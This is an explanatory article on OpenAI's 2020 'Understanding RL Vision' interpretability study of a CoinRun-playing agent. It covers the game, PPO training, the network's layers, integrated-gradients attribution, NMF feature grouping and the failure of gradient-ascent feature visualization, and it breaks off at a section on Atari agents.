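# Feature visualization and attribution in a CoinRun agent: what OpenAI's 2020 study found and left unexplained

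## What did the study examine, and how does the agent work?

*Understanding RL Vision* examines what one small neural network learned while playing a video game, including what it detects in the picture on the screen and how those detections drive its outputs. Jacob Hilton, Nick Cammarata, Shan Carter, Gabriel Goh and Chris Olah published the study in November 2020 in Distill, an online journal of machine-learning research. The work came out of OpenAI. The game, CoinRun, is a simple platformer in which a character runs and jumps from left to right, avoids hazards and picks up a coin at the end. The trained network played it well, failing about 1 level in 200.

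The study belongs to interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from the computations inside it. The researchers gave two reasons for studying a game-playing agent. First, networks trained by reward seem likely to be part of increasingly influential AI systems, so people should be able to inspect them and learn how they might fail. Second, games like CoinRun are a good test bed for interpretability methods because they lie on the boundary between what an agent can memorise and what it must learn as a general skill. The team released its code, the trained weights and interactive interfaces for browsing the network's layers.

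### The game

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues introduced CoinRun in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to measure whether agents learn skills that carry over to levels they have never played. The character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Hitting an obstacle kills the character. A level ends when the character gets the coin, dies, or reaches 1,000 time steps. The only reward is for getting the coin, and it is always the same size. Because the coin is always at the far right, heading for the coin during training is the same as heading for the end of the level.

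Buzzsaws stay in place. Enemies move left and right, come in several designs and leave white trails. Lava fills the bottom of the chasms. Boxes are harmless, and the character can walk past them or land on them.

The agent has nine actions: left, right, up, down, the two upward diagonals, and three buttons labelled A, B and C that do nothing. (The original game had one idle action; OpenAI added two more for use in other games.) A few of the agent's mistakes make sense only if you know some quirks of the controls. After the agent presses up, the character jumps only after the next action that isn't up. Pressing down straight after up cancels the jump, while pressing down on top of a box makes the character step off. Left and right have a weaker effect in mid-air.

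A program builds each level at random from a number called a seed, a technique that game designers call procedural generation. The program first draws a difficulty from 1 to 3, which affects how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear. With 2<sup>32</sup> possible seeds, an agent can train for a very long time and rarely play the same level twice. Agents trained on too few levels memorise them. In the 2018 paper, Cobbe and colleagues trained one type of network on 100 levels, and it completed 99% of those but 67% of new ones. When they trained it on unlimited levels, both figures were 98%.

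At each time step the agent receives one colour image of 64×64 pixels, centred on the character. A still image cannot show motion, and a player needs to know the character's velocity to time a jump. Cobbe and colleagues considered giving the network several successive frames or a memory, but the agent learned fastest when they drew the velocity into the image as two small grey squares in the top left corner. The shade of the left square gives horizontal velocity, from black (full speed left) to white (full speed right), and the shade of the right square gives vertical velocity, from black (full speed down) to white (full speed up).

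CoinRun exists in two versions, which differ mainly in whether they include the velocity squares. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced a revised CoinRun as part of Procgen Benchmark, a suite of 16 procedurally generated games that share a set of 15 actions. The Procgen version leaves out the squares, which Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues say makes the game significantly harder. Hilton and colleagues used the original. Testing a network trained with the squares in the Procgen version is complicated because the missing squares make its input unfamiliar, even when nothing else has changed.

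### Policy, value function and training

In reinforcement learning, the agent receives an observation, takes an action and sometimes gets a reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters, or weights, to make rewards more frequent. Nobody labels the coins and buzzsaws, so if the network develops a coin detector, it's because detecting coins helped it earn or predict reward.

The network in the study turns each observation into two things. The first is the policy, which gives a probability to each of the nine actions; the next action is a random draw from those probabilities, so even a good policy now and then produces an unlucky move. The second is the value function, an estimate of the reward still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

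$$V(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $x$ is the current situation, $r_t$ is the reward $t$ steps from now, and $\gamma$ is the discount rate, which the team set at 0.999.

This sum is easier to describe in CoinRun than in most games, because the only reward is for reaching the coin and its size never changes. If the coin counts as 1, the sum is $\gamma^T$ when the agent reaches it after $T$ steps, and 0 when the agent dies or runs out of time. The value function therefore estimates the probability of reaching the coin, reduced by a tenth of a percent for each step of delay. Cobbe and colleagues had chosen a discount rate of 0.999 for the 2018 paper because an optimal agent needs between 50 and 500 steps per level. At that rate, certain success is worth 0.951 if it is 50 steps away and 0.606 if it is 500 steps away. With a discount rate of 0.99, the second figure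 would fall below 0.01, and the coin would barely affect the value at the start of a long level.

The discount makes the value slightly ambiguous. A value of 0.95 could mean that the agent will safely reach the coin in 50 steps, or that the coin is close but the agent has a one-in-twenty chance of dying first. The value is therefore only an approximate probability of success, particularly early in a level.

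The team trained the network with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO is an actor-critic method: the policy is the actor, and the value function is the critic that grades it. The grade is called the advantage, and in its simplest, one-step form it is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

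where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$. Suppose the value stands at 0.90 before a jump and at 0.80 just after it, with no reward in between. The advantage is then about −0.10: the jump turned out worse than the critic's estimate, and training makes it less likely in similar situations. In practice the algorithm blends such differences over many steps, because a single one is noisy.

PPO alternates between two phases. The current policy plays for a while, and the algorithm then improves the network on the recorded play by raising this quantity:

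$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right) - c_1\left(V(s_t) - V_t^{\text{targ}}\right)^2 + c_2\, S(s_t)\right]$$

The ratio $\rho_t$ compares the new probability of the action taken with its old probability, and $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage. Clipping removes any gain from moving the ratio too far in one round. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a typical setting, the probability of an action that turned out well can rise from 0.5 to 0.6 before the incentive disappears. The middle term, weighted by $c_1$, penalises errors in the value estimate. The last term, $S$, is weighted by $c_2$ and rewards randomness in the policy so that the agent keeps trying different actions. The objective trains the policy and value function together, as Schulman and colleagues require when the two share parameters.

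Hilton and colleagues trained the agent for about 2 billion time steps, roughly eight times as long as the main experiments in the 2018 paper. They kept the usual PPO settings for CoinRun, except that they doubled both the number of parallel workers and the number of game copies per worker. Given the published settings, that means 1,024 games running at once instead of 256. Their network was smaller than the usual one and seemed to need the larger batches to play equally well.

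### The network, layer by layer

The early layers are mostly convolutional. A convolutional layer slides several small grids of weights over its input. At each position, it multiplies a grid's weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products, and a function called ReLU then replaces any negative result with zero. The resulting number, called an activation, measures how well the input at that position matches the pattern in the weights. A pattern detector applied at every position is called a channel. A channel that matched coins would produce a map of the screen with high activations where the coins are.

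Pooling layers between the convolutional layers shrink the map by merging each 2×2 block of activations into one. The final layers are dense layers, where every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer and the map-like arrangement disappears.

The table lists every layer of the network in order. The output sizes are calculated on the assumption that each convolution pads the edges of its input to keep the map the same size, which is common practice. The last column gives the patch of the observation that can affect a single unit.

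| Layer | Operation | Output size | Patch of observation per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 7×7 convolution, 16 channels | 64×64×16 | 7×7 |
| | 2×2 L2 pooling | 32×32×16 | 8×8 |
| 2a | 5×5 convolution, 32 channels | 32×32×32 | 16×16 |
| 2b | 5×5 convolution, 32 channels | 32×32×32 | 24×24 |
| | 2×2 L2 pooling | 16×16×32 | 26×26 |
| 3a | 5×5 convolution, 32 channels | 16×16×32 | 42×42 |
| | 2×2 L2 pooling | 8×8×32 | 46×46 |
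| 4a | 5×5 convolution, 32 channels | 8×8×32 | 78×78, wider than the image |
| | 2×2 L2 pooling | 4×4×32 | wider than the image |
| | Dense | 256 | whole image |
| | Dense | 512 | whole image |
| | Dense (output) | 10: 1 value, 9 policy | whole image |

With these sizes, the network has about 360,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards. About three quarters of them are in the dense layers, which turn detections into a value and a choice of action. These layers have no spatial layout, so researchers can't overlay their activations on the game screen.

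The patch sizes follow from a formula in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019). For a stack of layers with kernel widths $k_l$ and strides $s_l$ (the stride is how far the window moves at each step), one unit at the top depends on a patch of width

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i<l} s_i .$$

Each layer widens the patch by one less than its kernel width, multiplied by the factor by which earlier layers have shrunk the image. At layer 2b, the patch width is 1 + 6 + 1 + 8 + 8 = 24. The next pooling layer adds 2 and layer 3a adds 16, which makes 42. Another pooling layer adds 4 and layer 4a adds 32, for a total of 78.

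A 24×24 patch covers about a seventh of the observation's area, so a unit in layer 2b can respond to an object and its close surroundings but receives no input from the far side of the screen. Layer 3a can combine objects some distance apart. Layer 4a can combine objects anywhere on the screen, but the patches of units near the border fall partly outside the image. Under the padding assumed above, only the four central positions of the 8×8 map take in the whole image, and a corner unit covers about two thirds of the image's width and height.

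Hilton and colleagues started from the convolutional network in *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018), which described a system for training agents on many machines at once. Cobbe and colleagues found in 2018 that an agent with this network coped much better with new CoinRun levels than one with an older, simpler network. Hilton and colleagues made four changes to the IMPALA network, hoping to make it easier to interpret without making the agent play noticeably worse.

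- They used fewer convolutional layers and more dense ones, to leave more room for processing that isn't visual.
- They removed the residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and so let information bypass layers. Without them everything has to pass through every layer, and a researcher who examines one layer can be sure that nothing went around it.
- They made each pooling window exactly as wide as its stride. Overlapping windows count some positions more often than their neighbours, which leaves a grid pattern in the gradients, the measures of how strongly an output responds to small changes at each position.
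- They replaced max pooling, which keeps only the largest number in each window, with L2 pooling, which combines all of them through the square root of their squares' sum. The gradient of a maximum jumps when a different number takes the lead. The L2 version changes more smoothly.

The authors say the first change, reducing the number of convolutional layers to 5, mattered most. They put the original architecture at 12, though Espeholt and colleagues count 15 in their larger network. The reduction gathered the detectors for game objects into layer 2b, whereas a deeper network spread them over several layers and mixed them with features that were harder to interpret. The team therefore chose this architecture partly because their methods worked well on it, so their success here is weaker evidence that the methods would work on networks that haven't been simplified.

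The network also has no memory, so its output depends only on the current observation. If an enemy hides a buzzsaw for one frame, the buzzsaw is missing from that frame's input. The authors chose this design to avoid having to visualise several frames at once.

### One body, two outputs

The value output does not choose actions. The last layer has ten units, and each computes its own weighted sum of the same 512 numbers. One sum is the value. The other nine are the policy's raw scores, or logits, which a standard formula turns into probabilities:

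$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

where $z_a$ is the score of action $a$. The value appears nowhere in this formula. If someone deleted the value unit after training, the agent would play exactly as before. During training the value function did shape the policy, since it supplied the advantages, but in a finished agent it is a readout alongside the decision.

The policy and value function share every layer except the last. This sharing is a deliberate tradeoff in this kind of agent. *Phasic Policy Gradient* (2020) explains that separate networks avoid interference between the two training objectives, while a shared network lets each objective use helpful features that the other has helped to form. Sharing is also convenient for interpretability, because a feature found by analyzing the value function is at least available to the policy.

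The policy may not use it, because a feature that raises all nine scores by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, however much it changes the value. There is also evidence that choosing actions and estimating value require different information. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Garcin, McInroe and colleagues trained PPO agents on Procgen games with separate networks for the policy and the value function. Compared with a shared network's features, the value network's features carried 35% more information about which training level the agent was in, and the policy network's carried 20% less. The value network's features carried 48% less information about which action the agent had taken between two frames, and the policy network's carried 23% more. Hilton's agent used a single set of features for both tasks,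 and the architecture does not show how those features are divided between them.

Hilton and colleagues could have analysed any of the ten outputs, but they concentrated on the value function, which is conveniently a single number with a fairly plain meaning. Strictly, explaining the value only explains the network's estimate of the agent's prospects, and a further step is needed to explain why the agent jumped.

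## How does the method trace the value estimate back to objects on the screen?

A value estimate is a single number, such as 0.94, so it doesn't show which objects in the picture raised or lowered it. Hilton and colleagues find these objects in two steps. They first use an attribution method called integrated gradients to divide the value among the activations of layer 2b. This produces tens of thousands of numbers per observation, so they then use non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) to compress them into a few features. People name the features afterwards, mostly by looking at the patches of real observations that activate each one most strongly.

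### Dividing the value among the activations

The calculation treats the network as two functions joined at layer 2b. The lower part, $A$, turns an observation $x$ into that layer's activations, and the upper part, $F$, turns the activations into a value:

$$V(x) = F(A(x))$$

With the layer sizes given above, $A(x)$ consists of 32 channels at 32×32 positions, or 32,768 numbers. $F$ covers the eight layers that follow.

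The team stopped before reaching the pixels, although many attribution studies go that far. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues had argued against pixel attribution in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) because a pixel's meaning depends so heavily on the pixels around it. Learning that a detected coin raised the value is more useful than learning that a particular yellow pixel did.

A simple way to divide the value is to ask how sensitive it is to each activation. The gradient $\partial F/\partial a_i$ measures how fast the value changes as activation $a_i$ increases slightly. Multiplying it by the activation gives

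$$a_i\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}(a), \qquad a = A(x).$$

In lecture slides, Lee (2022) describes this kind of product as an approximation of the effect of setting the input to zero. The approximation replaces the function with its tangent line and uses the line's value at zero. It is exact if the function is a straight line. For example, if a coin channel has an activation of 4 and each unit of activation adds 0.01 to the value, the product is 0.04, and setting the channel to zero would lower the value by 0.04.

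The approximation fails when the output levels off. For example, $F(a) = \min(a, 1)$ rises with $a$ until it reaches 1 and then stays there. At $a = 3$ the slope is 0, so gradient times activation is also 0. But the output is 1, and without the activation it would be 0, so the attribution should be 1. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) makes this point with the same function, written as $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. A single ReLU unit is enough to cause the problem, and the upper part of the CoinRun network contains many.

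Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed as a remedy, measures the slope all the way up from zero. Multiply every activation by a number $\alpha$ and let $\alpha$ grow from 0 to 1. At 0 all the detectors are off, at 1 they have their actual activations, and in between they have the same pattern of activations at reduced strength. By the chain rule, the output changes along this line at the rate

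$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}F(\alpha a) = \sum_i a_i\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}(\alpha a).$$

Each term in the sum belongs to one activation. Integrating both sides from $\alpha = 0$ to $\alpha = 1$ turns the left side into the total change in output:

$$F(a) - F(0) = \sum_i \left( a_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}(\alpha a)\, d\alpha \right)$$

The expression in brackets is the attribution to activation $a_i$. Since $F(a)$ is the value $V(x)$, the attributions add up to exactly $V(x) - F(0)$. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness.

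Hilton and colleagues compare the calculation to a walk across a hillside. The height of the ground represents the output, and each compass direction represents an activation. Someone who walks north-east in a straight line gains some height from the northward part of each step and some from the eastward part. The two gains add up to the whole climb, even if the ground is flat at the end.

In the toy case, the slope is 1 while $3\alpha$ is below 1 and 0 after that. The integral is therefore 1/3, and the attribution is 3 × 1/3 = 1, which is the whole output.

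Because the attributions add up, a researcher can sum them over all channels to get a map of the screen, or over all positions to get one number per channel. If $F(0)$ is 0.90 and the value of an observation is 0.93, the attributions must sum to 0.03, perhaps +0.05 from a coin detector and −0.02 from a buzzsaw detector. Positive attribution raises the estimated chance of reaching the coin, so Hilton and colleagues call it "good news" and call negative attribution "bad news". The same calculation works for the score of any action.

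### The ten-point approximation

In practice, the team approximates the integral by calculating the gradient at ten points and taking the average:

$$a_i \cdot \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}\!\left(\tfrac{k}{10}\,a\right)$$

For the toy function at $a = 3$, the slope is 1 at the first three points (0.1, 0.2 and 0.3) and 0 at the other seven. The average slope is 0.3, and multiplying it by 3 gives an attribution of 0.9. This is 0.1 less than the exact value of 1 because the slope changes at $\alpha = 1/3$, which falls between two of the points.

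Sundararajan and colleagues recommend more points than this. They found that 20 to 300 were usually enough to bring the total within 5% of the right answer. They also advise comparing the sum of the attributions with the difference in output and adding points if the two disagree. Accuracy can improve slowly. In the toy case, 20 points still give 0.9, while 100 give 0.99. Ten points are probably enough to show that a nearby buzzsaw accounts for most of the negative attribution, but they are less reliable for comparing two attributions of similar size.

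The levelling-off in this network comes from the biases, the constants that each layer adds to its weighted sums. Nothing else breaks proportionality, since even ReLU and L2 pooling double their outputs when all their inputs double. Without biases above layer 2b, the slope would be the same all along the line, $F(0)$ would be zero, and integrated gradients would give the same answer as gradient times activation. Hilton and colleagues found that $F(0)$ is of the same order as the average value, so the biases matter and the two methods can give different answers.

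### What the baseline and the path leave out

The starting point of the line, called the baseline, determines what the attributions explain. Here they explain the difference between $V(x)$ and $F(0)$, but the display does not explain $F(0)$ itself.

Sundararajan and colleagues suggest choosing a baseline that represents a complete absence of signal and has an output near zero. The all-zero vector meets the first condition, since a zero after ReLU means that a channel's pattern is absent or too weak to register. It doesn't meet the second, because its output is near the average value, but that may be an advantage for CoinRun. The agent succeeds on nearly every level, so most of the value is the same from one observation to the next. With a baseline near the average, the attributions concentrate on what makes the current situation better or worse than usual.

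But with a zero baseline, inactive channels at layer 2b get no attribution. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that any input equal to its baseline receives zero attribution, regardless of how the network uses it. If the baseline for a photograph is a black image, the black pixels of a blackbird get no credit for identifying the bird. Similarly, if the value is high partly because there are no enemies ahead, the inactive enemy channel still gets zero attribution.

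The baseline is also artificial. Every CoinRun screen contains something that activates layer 2b, so during training the upper layers probably never received an all-zero input or the weakened patterns on the line between zero and the actual activations. Sundararajan and colleagues accept a similar compromise for text, where they use all-zero word vectors that match no actual word. Lundstrom and colleagues describe another way to attribute an output to hidden units, called conductance, which adds up the gradient that flows through each unit as the network's input moves from a baseline to its actual value. The activations would then always come from some image, though the images would be unnatural.

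The choice of a straight line also affects the attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(a_1, a_2)$ with $a_1 = 1$ and $a_2 = 3$. Along the straight line, $a_1$ is always the smaller of the two, so integrated gradients gives it the entire output of 1 and gives $a_2$ nothing. Shapley–Shubik, an older method from economics, raises the inputs one at a time and averages over every possible order, which gives each input one half. Both answers satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one over the other is somewhat subjective. A value function could easily behave like this minimum, for example if its estimate rose only when both a coin and a safe landing place were in view.

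Sundararajan and colleagues argued that path methods, the family that includes integrated gradients, are the only attribution methods that meet a few reasonable requirements. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that this claim is false as stated, and restored the result by adding another requirement. The original theorem comes from cost-sharing problems, where extra demand never lowers the total cost, but a neural network's output can fall when an input increases.

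In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every such method requires assumptions and that researchers should report the baseline and path with their results. Different methods can give very different explanations in practice. The survey cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

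An attribution also differs from the effect of removing a feature. Suppose two channels both detect the coin, each has an activation of 1, and the output is $\min(a_1 + a_2, 1)$. Integrated gradients gives each channel an attribution of 0.5. But if you switch off either one, the output stays at 1, because the other is enough. Sarpong and Commey warn against reading attributions as causal effects for reasons like this. A large negative attribution for a buzzsaw is good evidence that the network uses its buzzsaw detector to estimate the value, but only an experiment can show what would happen without the detector.

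### How NMF groups the channels

Even a perfect attribution would leave the researchers with 32,768 numbers for every frame. NMF reduces them by finding a small number of channel combinations that can approximately rebuild the data. It takes a table $M$ of non-negative numbers and looks for two smaller tables, also non-negative, whose product is close to it:

$$M \approx WH, \qquad W \ge 0,\quad H \ge 0$$

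If $M$ has $n$ rows and 32 columns and the researcher asks for $k$ features, then $H$ has $k$ rows and 32 columns. Each row of $H$ is a direction that specifies how much of each channel goes into one feature. $W$ has $n$ rows and $k$ columns, and it records how much of each feature is present in each row of $M$. The usual algorithms minimize the squared error in reconstructing $M$ from $W$ and $H$.

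For example, a table with three columns, one per channel, might have the rows (4, 2, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 5). NMF can rebuild it exactly from two directions, (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The first row is twice the first direction, the second row is the first direction itself, and the third row is five times the second direction. The first direction groups the first two channels because they rise and fall together.

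Because negative numbers aren't allowed, directions can only be added, so one direction can't cancel out too much of a channel in another. Olah and colleagues reported that this constraint makes the approximation less efficient, but that the resulting groups seemed more independent and easier to interpret than those found without it.

Hilton and colleagues tried NMF on both activations and attributions. Either way, they sampled a few thousand observations, spread out over the agent's play, and built a table with one row for each position in each observation and one column for each channel. A sample of 2,000 observations, for example, gives 2,000 × 32 × 32 = 2,048,000 rows and 32 columns. NMF doesn't use a row's position on the screen, so it treats a coin the same way wherever it appears.

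Activations are never negative after ReLU, so NMF can use them directly. Attributions often are negative, so the team split the table into two parts. The first keeps the positive attributions, the second keeps the absolute values of the negative ones, and every other entry becomes zero. For example, the row (0.03, −0.02, 0) becomes (0.03, 0, 0) in the first part and (0, 0.02, 0) in the second.

The team stacked the second half underneath the first, which in the example gives 4,096,000 rows and still 32 columns. Because both halves share the same columns, a single direction can describe buzzsaws whether they count as bad news or, less expectedly, as good news. Hilton and colleagues note that they could instead have put the halves side by side, which would have produced 64 columns and might have split one channel's good news and bad news into separate features.

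A related technique, semi-non-negative matrix factorization, requires only one of the two factors to be non-negative, so the original table can contain negative numbers. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) uses it to find interpretable features in the activations of language models.

### Why attributions give more relevant features

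NMF mainly reproduces the largest numbers in its table, because errors there add the most to the total error it minimizes. In a table of activations, the largest numbers come from whatever the network detects most strongly and most often, even if detecting it doesn't affect the output. Attributions are large only when a channel is active and the value estimate depends on it.

To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose a layer has three channels, which detect wall texture, coins and buzzsaws. Wall texture doesn't affect the value estimate, which rises by 0.04 for each unit of coin activation and falls by 0.02 for each unit of buzzsaw activation.

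| Position | Activations (wall, coin, buzzsaw) | Attributions (wall, coin, buzzsaw) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 8, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 2, 0 | 0, +0.08, 0 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 3 | 0, 0, −0.06 |

When NMF is limited to two features in this simple table, the error from leaving out a channel is the sum of the squares in its column. For the activations, that error is 164 for wall texture, 4 for the coin and 9 for the buzzsaw, so NMF keeps wall texture and the buzzsaw and drops the coin. For the attributions, the error is 0 for wall texture, 0.0064 for the coin and 0.0036 for the buzzsaw, so NMF keeps the coin and the buzzsaw and drops wall texture, although it was by far the most active channel.

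Something similar happened with the real agent. When Hilton and colleagues extracted 16 features based on activations, the first four on their list were a short left-facing wall, the velocity squares or the left edge of the screen, a long left-facing wall, and the left end of a platform. When they extracted four features based on attributions, they got buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or enemies moving right.

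This comparison is a little unfair to the activation-based method. Its 16 features also included coins and buzzsaws, further down the list, and NMF puts features in no particular order. A new run limited to four features might have produced different ones. But the result is what we would expect from how the method works, and Hilton and colleagues claim the advantage specifically for small numbers of features.

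"Relevant" here means relevant to the value estimate. A platform edge could determine when the agent jumps but have little effect on the value if the agent nearly always jumps correctly, so running the same procedure on the score for jumping might produce a different list of features. The method can also miss a feature that matters only in rare situations, since leaving it out adds little to the total error.

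The directions from both methods were close to one-hot, meaning that a single channel had nearly all the weight. NMF was therefore mostly selecting channels rather than combining them, probably because few of the important rows contain large numbers in several channels at once. If each row has one dominant entry, as in the table above, the most efficient non-negative directions are the individual channels. A direction that mixed coins and buzzsaws would add a spurious buzzsaw to every coin, and no other direction could subtract it. The simplified architecture probably helped too, since it concentrated the object detectors in this layer.

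### The display

The basic display shows an observation next to two maps of the same screen, one for positive attribution and one for negative. Each feature has its own colour, and the legend shows image patches that strongly activate it. Pointing at a legend entry isolates that feature on the maps. The main published example uses the four features above. A viewer can see which objects raise the estimate, which lower it, and roughly where they are.

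The method traces the value estimate to objects only roughly, because the calculation stops at layer 2b. Each coloured spot stands for a unit that takes input from a 24×24 patch of pixels, and the attribution doesn't show which of those pixels were responsible.

The attributions are concentrated in very few places. Four features at 1,024 positions make 4,096 combinations of feature and position, and in the published example the top ten account for more than 80% of the total attribution, ignoring sign. If the attributions were drawn directly, they would appear as a few isolated dots whose strength is hard to judge. The full interface therefore spreads each one over nearby positions, with stronger attributions covering a larger area. This makes their strength easier to judge but their location less exact.

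Reducing 32 channels to a few directions leaves out some of the attribution, which the interface shows as an extra feature called the residual. Suppose the attributions at one position are +0.05 in the coin channel and +0.02 in a channel that none of the directions includes. The coin feature accounts for the +0.05, and the +0.02 goes into the residual. A large residual means that the named features explain only part of the estimate. Large residuals tend to occur in unusual frames, where attributions can behave strangely in other ways too.

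The full interface shows this display for every frame of a complete run through a level. It adds video controls, a timeline of compressed observations, the network's outputs, and the action the agent sampled at each step. If the value estimate suddenly drops, the researcher can go to that frame, see which feature's negative attribution has grown, and compare it with the screen and the agent's next action.

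### What came from the 2018 work

Much of this design comes from an earlier paper, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. Chris Olah and Shan Carter were among the co-authors of both that paper and the CoinRun study. In the earlier paper, Olah and colleagues combined attribution, matrix factorization and feature visualization in interactive displays for GoogLeNet, a network that classifies photographs. They measured attribution with gradient times activation, but said almost any other method could be used instead.

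Olah and colleagues applied non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) to the activations from one photograph at a time. In a demonstration with a picture of a dog and a cat, the program divided a layer's activations into six groups without using attribution. It then calculated how much each group contributed to the labels "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat". The groups were specific to that photograph, and the researchers said that reusing them on another image would not be effective.

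The 2018 article had already proposed factorizing attributions to find out what caused a network's present behaviour. Hilton and colleagues applied this to a game-playing agent. They replaced gradient times activation with integrated gradients, and they calculated the directions once from thousands of observations instead of separately for each image. The second change makes the timeline useful because a colour has the same meaning in every frame. Using the same directions throughout probably worked because CoinRun builds all its levels from the same small set of objects, whereas photographs can contain almost anything.

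In 2018, Olah and colleagues wrote that existing attribution methods were probably not quite right, and that the result might depend on the path when inputs interact. They trusted attribution most between adjacent layers, where the relationship is nearly linear. Over longer distances, they found that attributions to high-level features were much more consistent than attributions to the input. Layer 2b is a middle case. Its channels detect whole objects, which is encouraging, but eight more layers separate them from the value estimate.

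## How do we know what each feature detects?

An NMF direction is a list of 32 channel weights, and we can't tell from the list whether the direction responds to coins or to walls. Hilton and colleagues worked that out from images, a method called feature visualization. They first tried the standard technique, which builds an image from scratch to activate a chosen unit as strongly as possible. It failed beyond the first layer, so they used real observations from the game instead.

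### Building an image by gradient ascent

Training keeps the images fixed and changes the weights. Gradient ascent on an image keeps the weights fixed and changes the image. A researcher picks a unit, starts with random noise, and calculates how the unit's activation $a(x)$ would respond to a small change in each pixel of the image $x$. Every pixel then moves a little in whichever direction raises the activation:

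$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \eta\,\nabla_x a(x_k)$$

The number $\eta$ sets the step size. After many steps, the image should contain the pattern that the unit detects. The target can also be a whole channel or a direction.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used this method in *Feature Visualization* (2017) to produce detailed images for units in GoogLeNet, including curves, fur and several kinds of ball. They thought its main advantage over searching through real images was that it separates what causes an activation from what merely accompanies the cause. In CoinRun, for example, coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If a unit's strongest examples all show a coin near a wall, we can't tell from them which one the unit detects, but a synthetic image could show one without the other.

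But an unconstrained search usually ends in noise, with fine-grained patterns that activate the unit strongly but never occur in real images. These patterns are closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a network to make mistakes. Researchers therefore constrain the image, which they call regularization. A mild constraint is to shift the image at random by a few pixels before each step, so that only patterns that survive small shifts can grow. A stronger one is to allow only images that a second, generative network can produce. The strongest is to choose among real images. Stronger constraints make the images more realistic, but researchers again risk mistaking something that often appears with the cause for the cause itself.

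### Clouds of colour

Hilton and colleagues optimized images to activate individual neurons in their agent and in GoogLeNet. In each network, they targeted the central neuron in each of the first three channels of the first layer and of a middle layer, which for the agent was layer 2b. The first layers gave comparable results. In the middle layer, the method worked well for GoogLeNet but produced only featureless clouds of colour for the agent.

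Gradient ascent is simplest in the first layer, where a unit computes a weighted sum of pixels, $a(x) = w \cdot x + b$. As long as the unit is active, the gradient is $w$ for any image, so gradient ascent adds a multiple of those weights to the image. In later layers, the gradient depends on the image and has to pass back through every layer below.

The team tried to repair the method by changing the optimization, including increasing and decreasing the random shifts. Rotating and rescaling the image can help with photographs but suits CoinRun less well, because its screens always have the same orientation and scale. The middle of the images tended to fill with extreme colours (the eight colours whose red, green and blue values are each at their minimum or maximum). The team penalized first-layer activations to discourage these colours, but this only shrank the region they filled.

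They also changed the optimization target. The caricature objective searches for an image whose activations have the largest possible dot product with those of a reference image, which exaggerates whatever the layer detected in the reference. Another objective maximizes an NMF direction instead of a single channel.

Finally, they changed the training. They retrained the agent on a version of the game with randomly generated sprites, the small pictures that represent objects. They also added noise to the observations, both independently for each pixel and in spatially correlated patches, and briefly tried adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately misleading inputs. Nothing they tried noticeably improved the images.

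Hilton and colleagues believe the reason is that CoinRun doesn't require much visual ability. An agent can recognize everything it needs from small configurations of pixels. For example, if coins were the only things in the game with a yellow pixel directly above a dark brown one, a detector for that pair would find every coin. Gradient ascent could then maximize the detector's activation without drawing anything round, and the rest of the image could take any colours that happened to increase it.

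Such a shortcut is reliable only on images like those in training, but gradient ascent can produce almost any other kind of image. An observation has 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 colour values, each with 256 levels, so there are 2<sup>98,304</sup> possible images, and hardly any of them look like CoinRun.

This explanation is plausible, but the team did not test it directly. It is consistent with two other observations. The lowest layers seem to consist mostly of memorized colour configurations, and attribution is concentrated at very few positions. The retraining experiment is harder to reconcile with it, because random sprites should make fixed pixel patterns less useful, yet the images did not improve. The team's explanation is that simple visual shortcuts still solve the modified game. The failure is also relevant to the team's diversity hypothesis, which links interpretable features to varied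 training data.

### Mixed results on Atari games

Researchers had already struggled to use gradient ascent on agents trained to play Atari games, although one study got some readable images. In *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018) released trained agents for 55 games and software for inspecting them. They optimized stacks of four grey 84×84 frames, the input these agents receive, and concentrated on two kinds of agent, DQN and Rainbow.

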